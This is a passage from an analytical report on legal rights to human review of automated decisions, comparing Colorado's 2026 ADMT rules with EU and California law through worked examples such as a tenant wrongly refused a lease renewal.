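| California privacy regulations (Los Angeles) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
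| Colorado's act (Denver) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the landlord rebuts the presumption | Yes, unless the landlord rebuts the presumption |

The Los Angeles row assumes that the landlord is large enough for California's privacy law to cover it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many automated systems fall outside the regulations because of that law's limits. A landlord with several thousand flats is probably covered, but a small one may not be.

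If the employee skims the report, the result in Manchester would depend on whether he really took the data into account, and in Los Angeles on whether 90 seconds of reading counted as analysis. A judge in either city could reasonably decide either way. In Denver, the presumption would favor the tenant, so the landlord would have to show that the employee had information beyond the score, enough time to consider it and the authority to disagree. That would be difficult if a log recorded that he spent 90 seconds on the report.

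The careful employee is a harder case. He did what a good reviewer should do, so it seems reasonable for the law to treat his decision as human. But the tenant still needs someone to look at a document proving that the eviction was not hers. In Denver, the landlord could rebut the presumption by showing that the employee was careful, and the tenant might then lose the act's protection.

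## The right to a second review by a qualified person

A careful first review can still end in a mistake, as when a court clerk misinformed the landlord's employee about the tenant's eviction record. In a second review, the tenant can send proof that the eviction was somebody else's, and the person who reads it can change the decision.

A second reviewer may notice something the first one missed, or see evidence he never had. Reviewer A left 40 of the lender's 100 errors in place. Suppose all 40 were wrongful refusals, all 40 applicants asked for a second review, and the second reviewer also caught 60% of errors but made her mistakes independently of A. She would correct 24 of the 40. A colleague who reads the same file on the same screen for the same manager would probably repeat many of A's mistakes and correct fewer than 24.

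New evidence often helps more, because a reviewer who sees another woman's date of birth on the eviction record does not have to predict anything. But the tenant must learn what the landlord held against her in time to dispute it, and the reviewer must be free to act on the evidence she sends.

### Colorado's standards for reviewers

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which became law in May 2026, has unusually detailed rules on second reviews. It gives people a right to ask for one after an adverse decision that a machine materially influenced. According to ColoradoBiz, the act's definition of "meaningful human review" requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, to be trained for the task, to consider the relevant available evidence, and not to simply default to the machine's output.

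A tenant in Denver can use this right even if a person took part in the first decision. But the act leaves out many of the people with the strongest moral claim to a good review. It covers decisions about public benefits, but according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law says the act does not apply to state and local governments. A claimant whose county office signs off on her refusal without reading her documents would have no right to a second review under this law.

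The act left the details to the Department of Law, which published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, after receiving more than 60 comments. It adopted the rules on 19 November. As Moore & Van Allen explain, the adopted rules still need an opinion from the state's attorney general and become final 20 days after publication. A court order also delays enforcement.

Rule 7.7 of the August draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required that, "whenever feasible", a qualified reviewer be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. This helps because people tend to defend their own judgements, and a junior employee may not want to tell her manager that he was wrong. But the draft required independence only from the original decision-maker,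 so a second employee in the same leasing office would qualify even if both worked to the same targets.

The reviewer also had to understand the subject well enough for the harm at stake, so a person reviewing an eviction-related refusal would need to know more than one reviewing a refused store card. The draft listed training in accuracy and objectivity, in the information the machine had used, and in the subject itself. The subject training had to teach the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would be worth reading. This requirement is sensible, since a reviewer who does not know that courts sometimes mix up people with the same name has no reason to check. The draft did not require the deployer to test whether trained reviewers caught errors.

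Senior managers were not allowed to steer the reviewer's decisions, and the deployer had to protect her from retaliation. A landlord that told its reviewers to reverse no more than 5% of refusals would presumably have broken the rule against steering, as would the Polish managers who banned their advisers from overriding the algorithm. It would be harder to detect a manager who never mentions reversals but promotes the employees who make the fewest.

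The October draft allowed outside reviewers as well as the deployer's own staff. The deployer would remain accountable, and the contract had to keep it from influencing individual reviews. It could supervise the outside firm's administration and general performance but not particular outcomes. An outside reviewer doesn't work for the leasing office, but her firm will still want the landlord to renew its contract. If the landlord could choose among several review firms, it might favour one that rarely reverses decisions, without mentioning a particular case.

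### Machine help and time limits

The August draft barred automated decision systems from assisting in a second review. Without this rule, a landlord could answer a complaint about one score by giving the reviewer a second score, and she might defer to that too. The October draft let reviewers use tools that only summarise, organise, translate or present information. Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review. Under the act, a tool that only translates or summarises is not automated decision-making technology, so reviewers may still be able to use one, depending on how the department interprets the final wording.

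The ban is less protective than it sounds, because the reviewer can still see the original score. In the pathology experiment described earlier, experts who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice seldom gave up a correct judgement. A landlord could copy this by having the second reviewer read the tenant's evidence and write down a provisional view before opening the screening report, but the August draft did not require it. A summary that omits the crucial document can also mislead the reviewer and so influence the result, even if the tool recommends nothing.

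The time limits stayed the same throughout. The deployer has 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days from receiving it to finish the review and reply.

| | August draft | October draft | Adopted in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine help | Automated decision systems may not assist | They may not perform the review, but tools that only summarise, translate or organise may help | AI may not assist |
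| Time limits | 10 days to acknowledge, 45 to finish | The same | The same |
| When a deployer may decline | When review is not commercially reasonable, which the deployer has to prove | The same test, with food, shelter and required medical care as examples of basic needs | When review is not commercially reasonable, which the deployer has to support with specific evidence |

For some people, 45 days is too long. If the tenant's lease ends in 30 days, she could be out of her flat for two weeks before the landlord answers, and someone else may be living there by then. The August draft required the deployer to suspend the adverse decision during the review "where possible", which here would mean letting the tenant stay until the landlord replied. This might cost the landlord little if she kept paying rent.

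In hiring, a suspension is harder to arrange. An employer that rejects 77 of 87 applicants after an AI ranking would have to hold the post open for a month and a half if even one of the 77 asked for a review. It could instead fill the post and offer the next one to an applicant whose review succeeds, but that is a weaker remedy. When a store card is refused, there is nothing to suspend, because the applicant never had the card.

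### The three examples in the August draft

The August draft discussed three cases. In the first, a property company uses an automated system to decide whether to renew the leases of low-income tenants. The system considers each tenant's payments over two years and any violations of the rental agreement. It predicts that one tenant is unlikely to pay, and the company refuses to renew her lease. She asks for her data and finds that it lists violations but omits that an investigation had cleared her of some. She sends proof and asks for a review.

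The reviewer first has to decide what kind of review could change the result. Rerunning the system would be pointless, because it would still lack the information that the investigation had cleared the tenant. The reviewer therefore has to read the tenant's evidence and decide whether it changes the outcome. Under the draft, this review was presumed to be commercially reasonable because housing is a basic need.

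This is close to the duty of due consideration that Grant and colleagues defend, and it gives the right result for the tenant with the stranger's eviction record. It also goes further than the UK regulator's draft criteria, which concern the data behind the original decision.

In the second example, the data is correct. The tenant has no violations and has always paid her rent in full and on time, but the system predicts that she will not pay. The reviewer suspects a malfunction, so a meaningful review requires auditing the system. If the audit finds a fault, the company can fix the system and repeat the decision. If it cannot fix the fault, the reviewer has to review the tenant's evidence from scratch.

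The example does not cover what happens if the audit finds no fault, which seems at least as likely as finding one. A system can work as intended and still be wrong about a person. Suppose it refuses everyone with a predicted 30% chance of falling behind, and its predictions are well calibrated. Of every 100 tenants given that figure, about 70 would have paid. Auditors would correctly report that the system is working, which would not help those 70.

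The example also puts the two kinds of review in an odd order. Auditing a scoring model requires technical staff and access to the model, and a landlord that buys scores from a screening firm may have neither. Anyone in the leasing office can read two years of rent payments in a few minutes. It would make more sense to read the tenant's record first and audit the system if the score still seemed impossible to explain. Although an audit could also protect other tenants, this tenant asked about her own lease.

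In the third example, a customer applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and is turned down. She asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the system was working properly, sees that her credit score is below the store's threshold, and confirms the refusal. The reviewer does not have to examine the evidence behind the score.

That seems acceptable for a store card, because the customer can pay another way and can use her separate right to correct her credit score if it is wrong. But the same reasoning would be dangerous for a lease. The tenant's score of 52 was also below her landlord's threshold of 60, and the software calculated it correctly from the data it had. If the reviewer only had to confirm that the system worked as expected, nobody would find out that the eviction belonged to someone else. The draft avoided this result by making the type of review depend on the person's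 circumstances and what she says in her request. A tenant who knows to mention missing evidence therefore gets someone to read it, but one who writes only "I think this is wrong" may just get confirmation that the system worked as expected.

### Whether a reversal shows that the review was good

The August draft also stated that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reversal does show that the reviewer had the power to change the decision, which many reviewers lack in practice. It also means the recipient got what she wanted, so she is unlikely to complain about how the reviewer reached the result.

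A reversal is poor evidence that the reviewer considered the case. If Reviewer A worked in the same office as Reviewer C, who reverses decisions at random, Reviewer C would make 300 of their 378 combined reversals, or 79%.

A deployer could also use the rule strategically. Suppose an insurer receives 100 requests for a second review. It grants the 40 smallest claims automatically, because paying them is cheaper than reading the files, and rejects the other 60 without opening them. It could then point to 40 meaningful reviews, even though the people with the 60 largest claims received no review.

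Most refusals may be correct, and a careful reviewer should uphold those, so an upheld decision is not in itself a sign of a bad review. The reviewer's reasons are better evidence of the review's quality, especially if they address the specific document the recipient sent. The August draft required such reasons in the reply.

The adopted rules keep a related idea in the part about whether a machine influenced the original decision. Staney notes that an employer can rebut the presumption of influence partly with evidence that its decision was inconsistent with the machine's output. The inference is stronger there because a person who departs from a score has probably not deferred to it, though she may still have ignored everything else in the file.

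### What counts as commercially reasonable

A deployer has to offer a second review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Without a limit like this, a shop would have to fully investigate every refusal of a store card, but a limit that is too generous would let deployers decline whenever a review was inconvenient.

The August draft listed seven factors, none of them decisive: the type of review required, the size of the harm, whether it was reversible, the value of reading the available evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The version adopted in November also includes harm, cost, feasibility and the availability of qualified staff as factors, according to the National Law Review (2026), and a company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

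Each extra review costs a large landlord little. If 100 of its 1,000 expiring leases are flagged for refusal in a year and eight tenants ask for a second review, spending two hours on each at $50 an hour would cost $800 in total. Setting up the system costs more, because somebody has to train the reviewers, create a request form and track deadlines. A landlord that had done none of this might argue that each review would be very expensive.

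The availability of qualified reviewers is a worrying factor because deployers decide whom to train. A lender that trains nobody could cite the shortage as a reason to decline reviews, while a competitor that invested in good reviewers would have no such excuse. Regulators could prevent this by asking whether the company could reasonably have found or trained someone. It helps that the company bears the burden of proof, since it would have to explain why no one was available.

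The August and October drafts also presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the decision caused "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". A deployer could rebut this by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The second defence is sound if a legal rule settles the case. If a grant programme is open only to people with incomes below $75,000 and an applicant agrees that she earns $90,000, a review cannot change the outcome. The defence is much less convincing when the decision rests on a prediction, because a landlord, for example, cannot know that a tenant's evidence would make no difference until somebody has read it.

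The word "irreversible" could also have caused trouble, because a landlord could argue that losing a flat is reversible if the tenant may find another. In the August draft's own lease example, a refused renewal counted as the denial of a basic need, and the presumption applied regardless of whether the tenant could find another home. That reading makes sense, since few people could pass a stricter test before they became homeless.

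SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks, asked the department to limit basic needs to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to state clearly that lending is not one of them. The October draft named food, shelter and required medical care as examples. Being refused a loan for a holiday is clearly different from losing a home, but excluding all lending would also exclude mortgages, which determine where people live.

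### Objections from companies and consumer groups

SIFMA also argued that the reviewer's competence and authority should matter, not her place in the organisation. A firm may have only one person who understands a complicated product, and someone unfamiliar with it could do a worse review than the person who made the first decision. That is a fair objection to a strict separation rule, but the August draft required separation only where feasible. In a large firm, even a competent reviewer would still find it awkward to admit her own mistake.

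Lenders were more concerned about time. AFSA (2026), the trade association for consumer lenders, warned that companies might have two months or less between the final rules and the start of the act to find qualified reviewers, train them and give them access to the evidence. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months, or for staged dates starting with the highest-impact obligations, such as human review. The department had offered to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind the department later. He also complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs.

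The complaint about time is strong for companies that have never reviewed their decisions, but weaker for those that tell customers a human already checks them. A landlord whose letters promise "a review by our team" should already have at least one employee who can review a file.

CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued in July that if people could demand a review of every shift assignment or schedule change, companies' staff would spend time on trivial cases and have less for people who had lost a job. Recipients should take this concern seriously, although the act now addresses most of it by excluding routine operational decisions. A manager may still classify a change of shifts as routine even when it makes the job impossible for a worker with small children.

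The US privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments calling for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argued more specifically in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people also need to know the grounds for the decision so that they can investigate what may be wrong and raise an objection that matters.

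The draft's own lease examples support Thornhill. The first tenant got a useful review because she had asked for her data, spotted what was missing and sent the proof. If she had received only a notice that an automated system was involved, she would not have known which document to send. The companies' objections and Thornhill's are partly compatible, because people who know why they were refused can write focused requests, which reviewers can handle faster.

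### Second reviews in Europe and California

The EU has no single equivalent of Colorado's right. The closest general rule is the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. Under the EU regulators' 2017 guidelines, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. This standard is good and close to Colorado's, but it applies only after a solely automated decision.

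The GDPR generally gives companies one month to respond to a request for a second review and allows two more months for complex requests. It does not require the reviewer to be someone who has not worked on the case before, and it does not suspend the decision while the request is pending.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, after a platform removes their post or closes their account. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. This applies whether a human or an automated system made the first decision. Very small platforms are mostly exempt.

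"Supervision" is a weaker requirement than "review". One qualified employee could supervise a system that drafts thousands of replies while reading very few of them. Colorado's ban on machine assistance would rule this out. A large platform has a practical reason to prefer the European rule, because it may receive more complaints in a day than its staff could read in a month. But a shop owner who depends on her account risks having a supervised machine repeat the mistake that closed the account.

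The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer to what the Uber drivers needed. It protects people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 10 requires companies to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Companies may not dismiss or punish staff for overriding a decision. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

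Article 11 adds a right to an explanation and a right to a review. It covers decisions that an automated system supported as well as those it made, so a company cannot avoid it by adding an employee at the end of the process. The company must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks of the request, a third of the time Colorado allows. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

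Two weeks matters to a driver who earns nothing while his account is closed. However, Article 11 does not require a reviewer who is new to the case, so the employee who closed the account could apparently also handle the complaint. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Since a directive mainly binds governments, a driver in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait before he can enforce these rights against the company.

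Zweifel-Keegan explains that in California, a business that makes significant decisions with automated technology must choose either to let people opt out and use another process or to let them appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the result. Some uses in admissions and hiring are exempt from both duties if the technology is used only to assess a person's ability to perform, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

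Most businesses will probably choose the appeal, because they pay for it only when someone complains, whereas an opt-out would require a second process from the start. An opt-out spares the recipient any automated judgment, but an appeal may be more useful to her, since she can respond to an actual decision and the reviewer already knows what she disputes. California has no general exception for reviews that are not commercially reasonable, but its rules apply only when no human was sufficiently involved in the original decision.

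| Law | Can someone ask if a human already took a real part? | Who reviews | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's act | Yes, if the machine materially influenced the decision | A trained person with authority to change it | Only where commercially reasonable |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | No | A person able to change the decision, according to the guidelines | Only decisions based on a contract or consent |
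| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Yes | Qualified staff supervise, and machines may help | Only online platforms, mostly larger ones |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Yes, if an automated system supported the decision | The platform, whose oversight staff must be competent and able to override | Only platform work |
| California's appeal exception | No | A person with authority to overturn the decision | The business can offer an opt-out instead |

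The tenant would have the strongest claim to a second review in Denver. If she drove for Uber in Amsterdam and the company closed her account, she could have a stronger claim to a review of that decision than of the one that led to the loss of her home.

### Whether a second review makes decisions seem fairer

People generally like the idea of an appeal, and two experiments suggest which part they value. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about an automated loan decision. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result.

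Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Both perceptions contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. One possible reason is that applicants can use a right to contest themselves, but must trust that human oversight is taking place.

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) reached a partly different result in *What's the Appeal?*. They asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision, which differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They thought a human review they could take part in was the fairest. Some valued it because it seemed more likely to end in their favour, and others because someone would understand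 their situation.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Yurrita and colleagues studied a human who oversees the original decision, while Lyons and colleagues studied one who reconsiders it afterwards. People may care little about oversight but a good deal about reconsideration, especially if they can speak to the reviewer. This fits Mashaw's view that people want a chance to explain themselves.

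Neither experiment measured the quality of the reviews. Participants judged descriptions, and a review that exists in name only can still be described well. Their opinions are a good reason to offer a review, but poor evidence of its quality. A deployer that wanted to seem fair could offer an attractive appeal form and let an employee reject every appeal. Recipients would probably think better of the process until they talked to each other and learned that all their appeals had been rejected.

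### How few people ask for a review

Usually, few people ask for a second review. Some of the best figures come from US health insurance, where patients have long had a right to appeal. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reported in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denied claims it examined. Insurers changed their decisions in 44% of those appeals and upheld the rest.

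KFF found higher figures for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval of treatment. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. A patient still hoping for treatment probably has more reason to appeal than one disputing a bill for past treatment.

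The share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower than 82%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor who will help, and some of the reversals followed new paperwork. These figures also cover insurance decisions of every kind, whether or not a machine was involved. Still, they make it hard to believe that almost everyone who accepted a refusal had been correctly refused. They also suggest that companies have less reason to fear a flood of requests than CCIA supposed.

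People who do not appeal may be those who most need to. The tenant with the score of 52 may worry about annoying a landlord whose reference she needs. Someone who works two jobs or reads little English is even less likely to write a convincing request. A right to a second review that people must request therefore tends to help those who are already better at dealing with bureaucracy.

This affects where a deployer should spend its money. Reviewer A left 40 applicants wrongly refused. If 12% of them asked for a second review, that would be about five people, and a second reviewer who catches 60% of errors would help three of them. Training her to catch 90% would raise that to four or five. If the lender instead persuaded half of the 40 to ask, she would help 12 without the extra training.

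Colorado's August draft contained several measures that might increase the number of requests. It required the notice of an adverse decision to include a direct link to the instructions and request form. Deployers had to offer at least two ways to submit a request at any hour, without requiring people to create a new account. The draft also prohibited retaliation against anyone who used these rights. These measures reduce some of the effort and fear involved, but a tenant who has three weeks to find a new home may still put off the request.

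## Reasons and records

A tenant who asks for a second review has to say what was wrong with the decision, but the landlord and the screening firm hold most of the information she needs. Even a detailed letter may explain only how the software calculated her score of 52. She could then dispute the score, but she would not know how the employee came to confirm it.

### Three explanations of one refusal

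The landlord could explain the machine's output, for example by telling her that an eviction record and a low income had lowered her score. It could give the reviewer's reasons for acting on the score, such as a belief that any eviction should rule out a renewal. Or it could provide evidence of the review, such as a log of the documents he opened and the time he spent on them.

If the eviction was a stranger's, an explanation of the output might be enough to reveal the mistake. But suppose the eviction was hers, from the year before she moved in, and she has paid her rent on time for the six years since. The data is correct and the software worked as designed, so an explanation of the score gives her nothing to dispute. Her complaint is that the employee ignored those six years, and she can make it only if she knows his reasons.

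If the reviewer wrote "score below 60, eviction on record", the applicant can point out what he left out. If he wrote that he had considered her payments and the eviction outweighed them, she needs evidence of the review to check whether that is true. A log might show that he never opened the payment ledger. But a log is not enough by itself, because a reviewer could spend 20 minutes on her file and then refuse her for complaining about repairs.

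Kerry Thornhill draws part of this distinction in a comment that Contestability published on the Colorado rules. Thornhill separates the factors that generated an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, and asks for records, made at the time, of what the human actually considered. In Thornhill's example, an employer tells a rejected applicant that it considered "employment information", which gives her nothing to investigate. If the employer had said that its records showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she could have checked the figure or questioned how the employer applied the requirement.

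### What supports a challenge

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving someone enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes this from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. A landlord who tells the tenant she would have passed with $400 more income a month is offering recourse, which assumes the refusal was right. If the eviction on her record is a stranger's, she would have to earn more to make up for an eviction that wasn't hers.

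Huang and Grote also point out that developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable, while a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself.

The statement about her income is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the output would change if some of the inputs were different. Software usually produces these by looking for a small change that would reverse the result. The explanation may be true but useless to her, since $400 more a month might lift her score above 60 and the eviction would still go unmentioned. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and suggest letting people test a limited number of their own. The tenant could then ask what she would have scored without the eviction, but only if she already knew it was in her file, and a copy of her data would show her that more quickly.

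Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define more exactly what it means for a decision to be wrong. The tenant's score can be treated as a percentage chance that she will pay her rent. The landlord means to renew if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the true chance for people with her real characteristics *x* and *τ* is the landlord's threshold of 60%. But the landlord has only the model's estimate, which uses whatever data is on file. A decision is "epistemically contestable" if the estimate and the true chance fall on different sides of the threshold, and "normatively contestable" if it is wrong about what the person will actually do.

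Suppose the true chance for someone with the tenant's real record is 71%, and the stranger's eviction cut the estimate to 52%. Under its own rule, the landlord should have renewed her lease. Another tenant might have accurate data and a true chance of 55%, but would in fact pay every month for the next year. The landlord would be wrong about him too, but it would have followed its rule correctly, and he could hardly prove the mistake before he had to leave.

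Explanations of a model rarely establish either kind of error. In one of Freiesleben and colleagues' examples, an explanation implies that an applicant would be more likely to get a loan if she asked for a larger one. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some applicants similar to her, but it does not show that the model is wrong about her, since a better model might also reject her application.

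They think three kinds of evidence justify a reversal: incorrect data about the person, evidence the model neglected that would change the result, and conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models. They appeal to the decision-maker's own principles because most disputes are negotiated and never reach a court. This approach suits the tenant, who can tell the landlord that she passes the landlord's own test once the incorrect record is removed.

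Conflicting predictions are harder for her to use. If four equally good models would give her 52, 57, 63 and 66, the landlord has no good reason to rely only on the first one. But only the screening firm could run the other three, and many people near a threshold would have similarly mixed results. When the models conflict, having a human decide on other evidence seems more sensible than reversing every such refusal.

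Both papers are about errors in a model's decision. When a reviewer takes part, a recipient can also ask why he did not catch the error. "You have another woman's eviction on my file, and your employee never opened the court record" is a stronger complaint than the first half alone. Proof that the review was nominal would be a reason for someone to review the case properly, but it would not by itself entitle the applicant to the lease, just as it would not have entitled Paul to his loan.

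### What deployers have to tell people

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the systems that the act lists as high-risk. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be based solely on the system's output, so a deployer cannot escape the duty by adding a human reviewer.

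The main elements of a decision could reasonably include the reviewer's reasons for agreeing with the machine. But the article does not mention evidence that the reviewer examined the case, so a deployer could give a plausible explanation of a review that hardly took place.

The tenant in Amsterdam may not be able to use this right. The list of high-risk systems includes hiring, public benefits and creditworthiness, but does not name tenant screening. She could argue that a score for paying rent is a credit score, and one of the act's recitals mentions housing among the services that credit scores affect. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on, so its practical start is uncertain.

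In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the older right to an explanation under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the firm might satisfy the duty by telling her how much different data would have changed the result.

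The last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, with the weaknesses that Huang and Grote describe. The ruling is also limited to solely automated decisions. Since *SCHUFA*, these can include a score that someone else draws on strongly, so a screening firm might have to explain the tenant's score of 52. But the ruling would not require the landlord to explain to her why its employee agreed with the score.

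Colorado's rules deal with the reviewer more directly. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law required the notice of an adverse decision to describe the roles of both the system and any human reviewer. Its sample notices are less helpful. One tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", and another tells an employee that two people reviewed a decision about her promotion. A deployer could send the same words after a nominal review. An example about security deposits is better because it tells the tenant that an employee reviews both the score and the inputs behind it.

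The draft also required notices to give the principal reasons for the decision, and vague references to internal policy were not enough. If a score was one of the reasons, the notice had to give the score and identify the data behind it. Published summaries disagree about whether the department kept this duty in October. According to Mondaq, it kept the description of the reviewer's role but removed the separate requirement for principal reasons, although the phrase remained in several examples. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) tells employers that notices must still include the principal reasons. Staney reports that, under the rules adopted in November, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days.

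The tenant in Denver might not have received the most useful part of the August notice, the description of the reviewer's role. Landlords who use a screening report often have to send a Fair Credit Reporting Act notice that identifies the screening firm and explains how to dispute the report. Under the draft, a landlord that sent one had to add instructions for requesting more information and an account of the tenant's new rights, but not the description of the reviewer's role. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that creditors can still use such federal notices under the adopted rules if the notices also satisfy state law.

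The information may also arrive too late. Under the October deadlines, a landlord could take 30 days to send the notice, 45 to provide the tenant's personal data and another 45 to complete a review. A tenant who wanted to see her data before asking for the review could wait 120 days, even if she replied to each letter the day it arrived.

California's privacy regulations require a business to give notice before it uses an automated decision system, and Zweifel-Keegan explains that the notice must include the human's role. After a decision, people can ask what the system's output was and how the business used it. But these rules apply only if no human was sufficiently involved, so a business that considers its reviewers good enough does not have to describe them.

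California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) requires a notice telling the worker that a human corroborated the decision. This gives a dismissed worker a specific claim to dispute, and an employer that did no review would have to lie. But the notice itself is not evidence of the review. A reviewer who looked only at a driver's file could honestly say that she had corroborated his low rating if the file contained a colleague's complaints. To assess her review, the driver would need to know what she had compared the rating with.

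### What a review record should contain

Rule 7.7(H) of Colorado's August draft listed six things that a deployer would have to record.

| Item | What it could help to show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's identity, authority and training | Whether she was able to change the decision | Whether she felt free to do so |
| The times of the review | That she had no time to read the file | Whether a longer review was careful |
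| The primary evidence available to her, including anything the recipient sent | That the crucial document was in the file | Whether she opened it |
| Her access to the system's intended use, limits, inputs and main factors | Whether she could have understood the output | Whether she did |
| Whether she approved, changed or overrode the output | How often she disagrees with the machine | Whether she was right to |
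| Her written justification | Whether she responded to the recipient's evidence | Whether she wrote it before or after making up her mind |

The list is good, but the item on evidence should cover what the reviewer opened as well as what she could have opened. Case-management software can often record this automatically.

A larger weakness is that the duty applied only to a second review. The leasing employee who first confirmed the tenant's score would not have had to record anything, although his review is the most likely to be nominal. The second reviewer would have had to justify her decision in writing without any account of how he reached his.

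The list also dates from August. The October draft moved the provisions on human review to Rule 8 and changed several of them, so the six items may not all have survived into the adopted rules. The act itself requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. According to IRMI, these may include version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. These examples all concern the software, so a landlord could keep every one of them and still be unable to say who looked at the tenant's case.

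The adopted rules give deployers another reason to keep records of the first review. In a hiring example that Staney quotes, a manager interviews every candidate, looks at their work samples and sees their AI scores. The rules still presume that the scores influenced the decision, but the employer can probably rebut this if it has evidence of the manager's own review. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision. Companies tracked only how quickly recruiters worked.

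This incentive works best for employers that want to escape the act. If the employer rebuts the presumption, the candidate loses the rights that depend on it, so the record mainly serves the employer. An employer that accepts that the act applies has less reason to document the first review. A direct duty to record every review would avoid this problem.

The UK regulator's audit advice comes closer to such a duty. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why, and to log human review decisions and the considerations behind the final decision. The second recommendation is more useful to a recipient, because most poor reviews end in agreement with the AI and would not appear in a log of overrides. Both are ways to meet the regulator's expectations in an audit, and neither gives the recipient a right to see the log.

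### Explaining only disagreement

In 2024, Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, found that officials using a UK immigration tool had to write an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. The finding came from documents that the group obtained through freedom of information requests. The Home Office uses the tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, to recommend cases to officials for enforcement and other action. It says that a human remains responsible for each decision. Even if that is true, the design makes it easier for officials to accept a recommendation than to reject it.

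The extra effort can be considerable. Suppose an official has to clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes, and an explanation takes five minutes to write. Each rejection then takes up the time for about two other cases. An official who rejects 20 recommendations spends 100 minutes writing explanations, while a colleague who accepts everything can spend that time on the files or finish early. An official who is unsure about a case therefore has a reason to accept the recommendation. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's did reject fewer figures.

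Requiring reviewers to explain only their disagreements also distorts the record. Reviewer A, who checked 1,000 loan decisions, made 60 corrections and 18 false overrides. An auditor could read her reasons for those 78 cases and might identify all 18 false overrides, but would find nothing on the 40 errors she missed. A manager who relied on that log might well tell her to disagree less, because the only mistakes in it would be false overrides.

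It is reasonable to ask officials to explain why they reject the tool's output. If the tool is usually right, rejections are more likely to be mistaken than acceptances, and the explanation may help someone to correct the tool. But in the same 100 minutes, the official could write a 30-second note on each of the 200 cases, naming the evidence that mattered most. Disagreeing would then take no longer than agreeing, and everyone affected would have at least one sentence to challenge. Colorado's August draft required a second reviewer to justify her decision whether she approved, changed or overrode the output.

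### Staffing reports and public registers

Some disclosures describe how an organisation reviews decisions in general. Under Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish reports every six months on the people who moderate their content. The reports must cover staff numbers for each official EU language, the moderators' qualifications and linguistic expertise, and the training and support they receive. Platforms must also report indicators of accuracy by language.

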